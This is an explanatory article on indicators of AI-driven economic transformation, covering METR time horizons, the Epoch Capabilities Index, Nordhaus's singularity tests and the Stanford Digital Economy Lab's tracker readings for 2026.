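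Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, observes that for decades people have bought just enough more information technology as prices fell to keep its share of the economy broadly constant. Suppose the price of computing falls by 40% a year. If a 1% price cut raises purchases by 1.2%, spending on computing grows to 2.8 times its starting level in ten years. If a 1% cut raises purchases by only 0.8%, spending falls to 36% of its starting level over the same period, even though computing capacity still grows very fast.

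**Human-equivalent AI workers** are an estimate of how much labour AI could supply, usually calculated by dividing computing capacity by the amount needed to match one person. By Binder's figures, one chip matches about 16 workers, so the 10.7 million H100 equivalents in US data centres in 2025 would match 174 million workers, or fewer if Binder's figures assume a faster chip. Yet the AI services sold that year were worth about $164 billion, enough to pay 1.6 million people $100,000 each.

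The first count measures what the chips might do if someone had software as capable as a person. The count is extremely uncertain because the plausible range for brain-equivalent computing spans four orders of magnitude. If a stock of chips matches ten million workers at the middle of that range, it would match 100,000 at one end and a billion at the other. The count's growth rate doesn't depend on where the true value lies in the range, but it does change if better software lets each chip do more.

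Even an accurate count would treat workers as interchangeable. AI that is excellent at programming but poor at plumbing adds little to output once plumbing is the bottleneck. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson instead asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure allows for uneven abilities, but it can't keep doubling, because a share that starts at 20% reaches 100% after only 2.3 doublings.

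### Scales of capability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI model's success rate at tasks of different lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5, this was about two hours and 17 minutes.

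Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one has doubled. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. That is about 11 doublings in six years, or a roughly 2,000-fold increase, while the world economy grew by a few percent a year.

One reason for the difference is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people who do them know little about the project, much like new employees. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

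In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap with OpenAI's figures also widened between June and October 2026, so the growth rate of the extrapolated horizons may not carry over to real work either.

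Within METR's own tasks, the growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

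The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and states that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. The scale has no true zero, so a model that scored 300 would not be twice as capable as GPT-5.

We can still compare rates of change, because they don't depend on where the scale starts. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, 2.3 times the six points a year for models without reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025. These comparisons can show that AI is improving faster, but not how much more it produces.

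When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to forecast economic output from that figure.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Several indicators together can reveal more than any one alone, because different things distort each. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which improvements in information technology would make growth keep accelerating. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near.

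Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates this approach every month in its Transformation Tracker, which uses only three of the tests. The tracker is part of a free platform of AI indicators that the lab launched in June.

| Nordhaus's test | Does the tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital | No. Timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret |
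| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital rises relative to output | No. Explosive growth could move the ratio either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded in standard accounts | No. Regular estimates are hard to find, though the lab plans to use GDP-B |

The ratio of capital to output is ambiguous because firms might build many data centres and robots before output rises much. Later, the ratio would have to fall. If machines do all the work, the growth rate is

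g = s / k

where s is the share of output that people reinvest after replacing worn-out capital, and k is the ratio of capital to annual output. With k at 3, the economy can't double faster than every 2.1 years, even if people reinvest everything. To double every year, it needs a k of 1.44 or less.

### Tracing capital through the supply chain

Two of the tracker's series estimate how close an industry is to reproducing itself without people. They measure what the lab calls the *network-adjusted private capital share*. If you spend a dollar on a product, some of it pays the maker's workers, some goes to the owners of the maker's capital, and the rest goes to suppliers, who divide their part in the same way. The network-adjusted share is the fraction of the dollar that owners of capital eventually receive:

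traced share = maker's own capital income + Σ (spending on each input × that input's traced share)

with every amount per dollar of sales. Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 of chips, pays $20 in wages and $40 to suppliers, and keeps $40 for the owners of its capital. If the suppliers' traced share is 50%, the chipmaker's is 40% + (0.4 × 50%) = 60%.

At a share of 100%, none of the product's price pays for labour anywhere in the supply chain. Machines and other capital could then make more of the product without workers, as in an all-machine von Neumann economy. The lab tracks the electronics industry and whichever industry has the highest share.

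The traced share can overstate or understate automation. If the chipmaker raised its price to $140 and its owners kept the extra $40, the share would rise to 71%, even though the factory needed as many workers as before. And if a few remaining workers did tasks that nobody could automate, their pay might rise so much that the share fell while automation advanced. The share also doesn't measure speed, since a fully automated industry would score 100% even if it took 20 years to double.

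### How the lab grades each series

The tracker has 12 series. The lab compares each one with what might have happened if its trend had stopped in 2010.

1. It transforms each series so that a rise points towards explosive growth. It converts a share p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit, so statistical models can't predict shares above 100%.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data from the start of the series, usually 1997, to 2019. Its model allows for runs of good or bad years by letting each departure from the trend depend on earlier ones.
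3. It simulates many artificial histories from that model and refits the model to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the trend.
4. From each refitted model, it simulates values after 2019, centred on the trend line's 2010 level.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated values.

| Position among the simulated values | Grade |
|---|---|
| 20th percentile or below | Contradictory evidence |
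| Between the 20th and 80th percentiles | Neutral evidence |
| From the 80th up to the 95th percentile | Mild evidence |
| 95th percentile or above | Strong evidence |

Because the lab measures change from 2010, a strong grade doesn't mean that a series has accelerated since generative AI arrived. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, both before and after 2010. By 2026 it is nearly five points above its 2010 level. If it normally strays from its trend by only a point or two, the lab would grade the rise as strong evidence. The lab designed the test this way because it regards a persistent trend as evidence.

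### The readings in 2026

In the readings of 1 July 2026, two grades were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. No series contradicted the idea of a transformation, but the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of one.

| Series | Grade |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and R&D as a share of private business assets | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
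| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Traced capital share, electronics | Neutral |
| Highest traced capital share in any industry | Neutral |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral |

If all 12 series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three to be graded mild or strong by chance. The probability of six or more would be about 2% if the series were independent, but they overlap. For example, three of them measure software or information equipment as a share of some kind of capital, so a single shift in what firms buy could raise all three. The count suggests that the US economy has become more dependent on software and capital since 2010, but this is far from explosive growth.

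BEA estimates that US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. At those rates, GDP would double in 32 and 16 years respectively. Even the higher rate is only about a seventh of Davidson's threshold. In the July readings, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent growth rates in labour productivity or total factor productivity.

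The two series that measure the traced capital share are perhaps the most informative of the neutral ones, because they concern self-reproduction directly. The share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

### What else could raise the strong indicators

The lab describes both strong series as continuing their historical upward trends, which began long before generative AI. Capital's share of income can rise without automation if companies gain the power to charge higher prices, rents rise, or workers lose bargaining power. Moving labour-intensive production abroad would also raise it, because the wages would then appear in another country's accounts.

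Accounting rules also affect capital's share of income. If the United States adopts the 2025 SNA's treatment of data, recorded profits will rise but wages won't. If capital receives 40% of income and the change adds 3% to GDP, capital's share rises to nearly 42%, even though firms produce the same things as before.

Software and R&D could take a larger share of business assets because drug companies do more research or because firms build fewer offices and factories. Higher pay for programmers could also raise the share, since statisticians value in-house software at cost. An AI boom might lower the share at first, because data centres and chips count as structures and equipment.

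In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. If capital's share rose by 15 percentage points in four years, a slow historical trend or a change in accounting rules would not explain it well. Higher profit margins could explain some of the rise, so the traced shares and labour productivity would help show whether machines were replacing workers.
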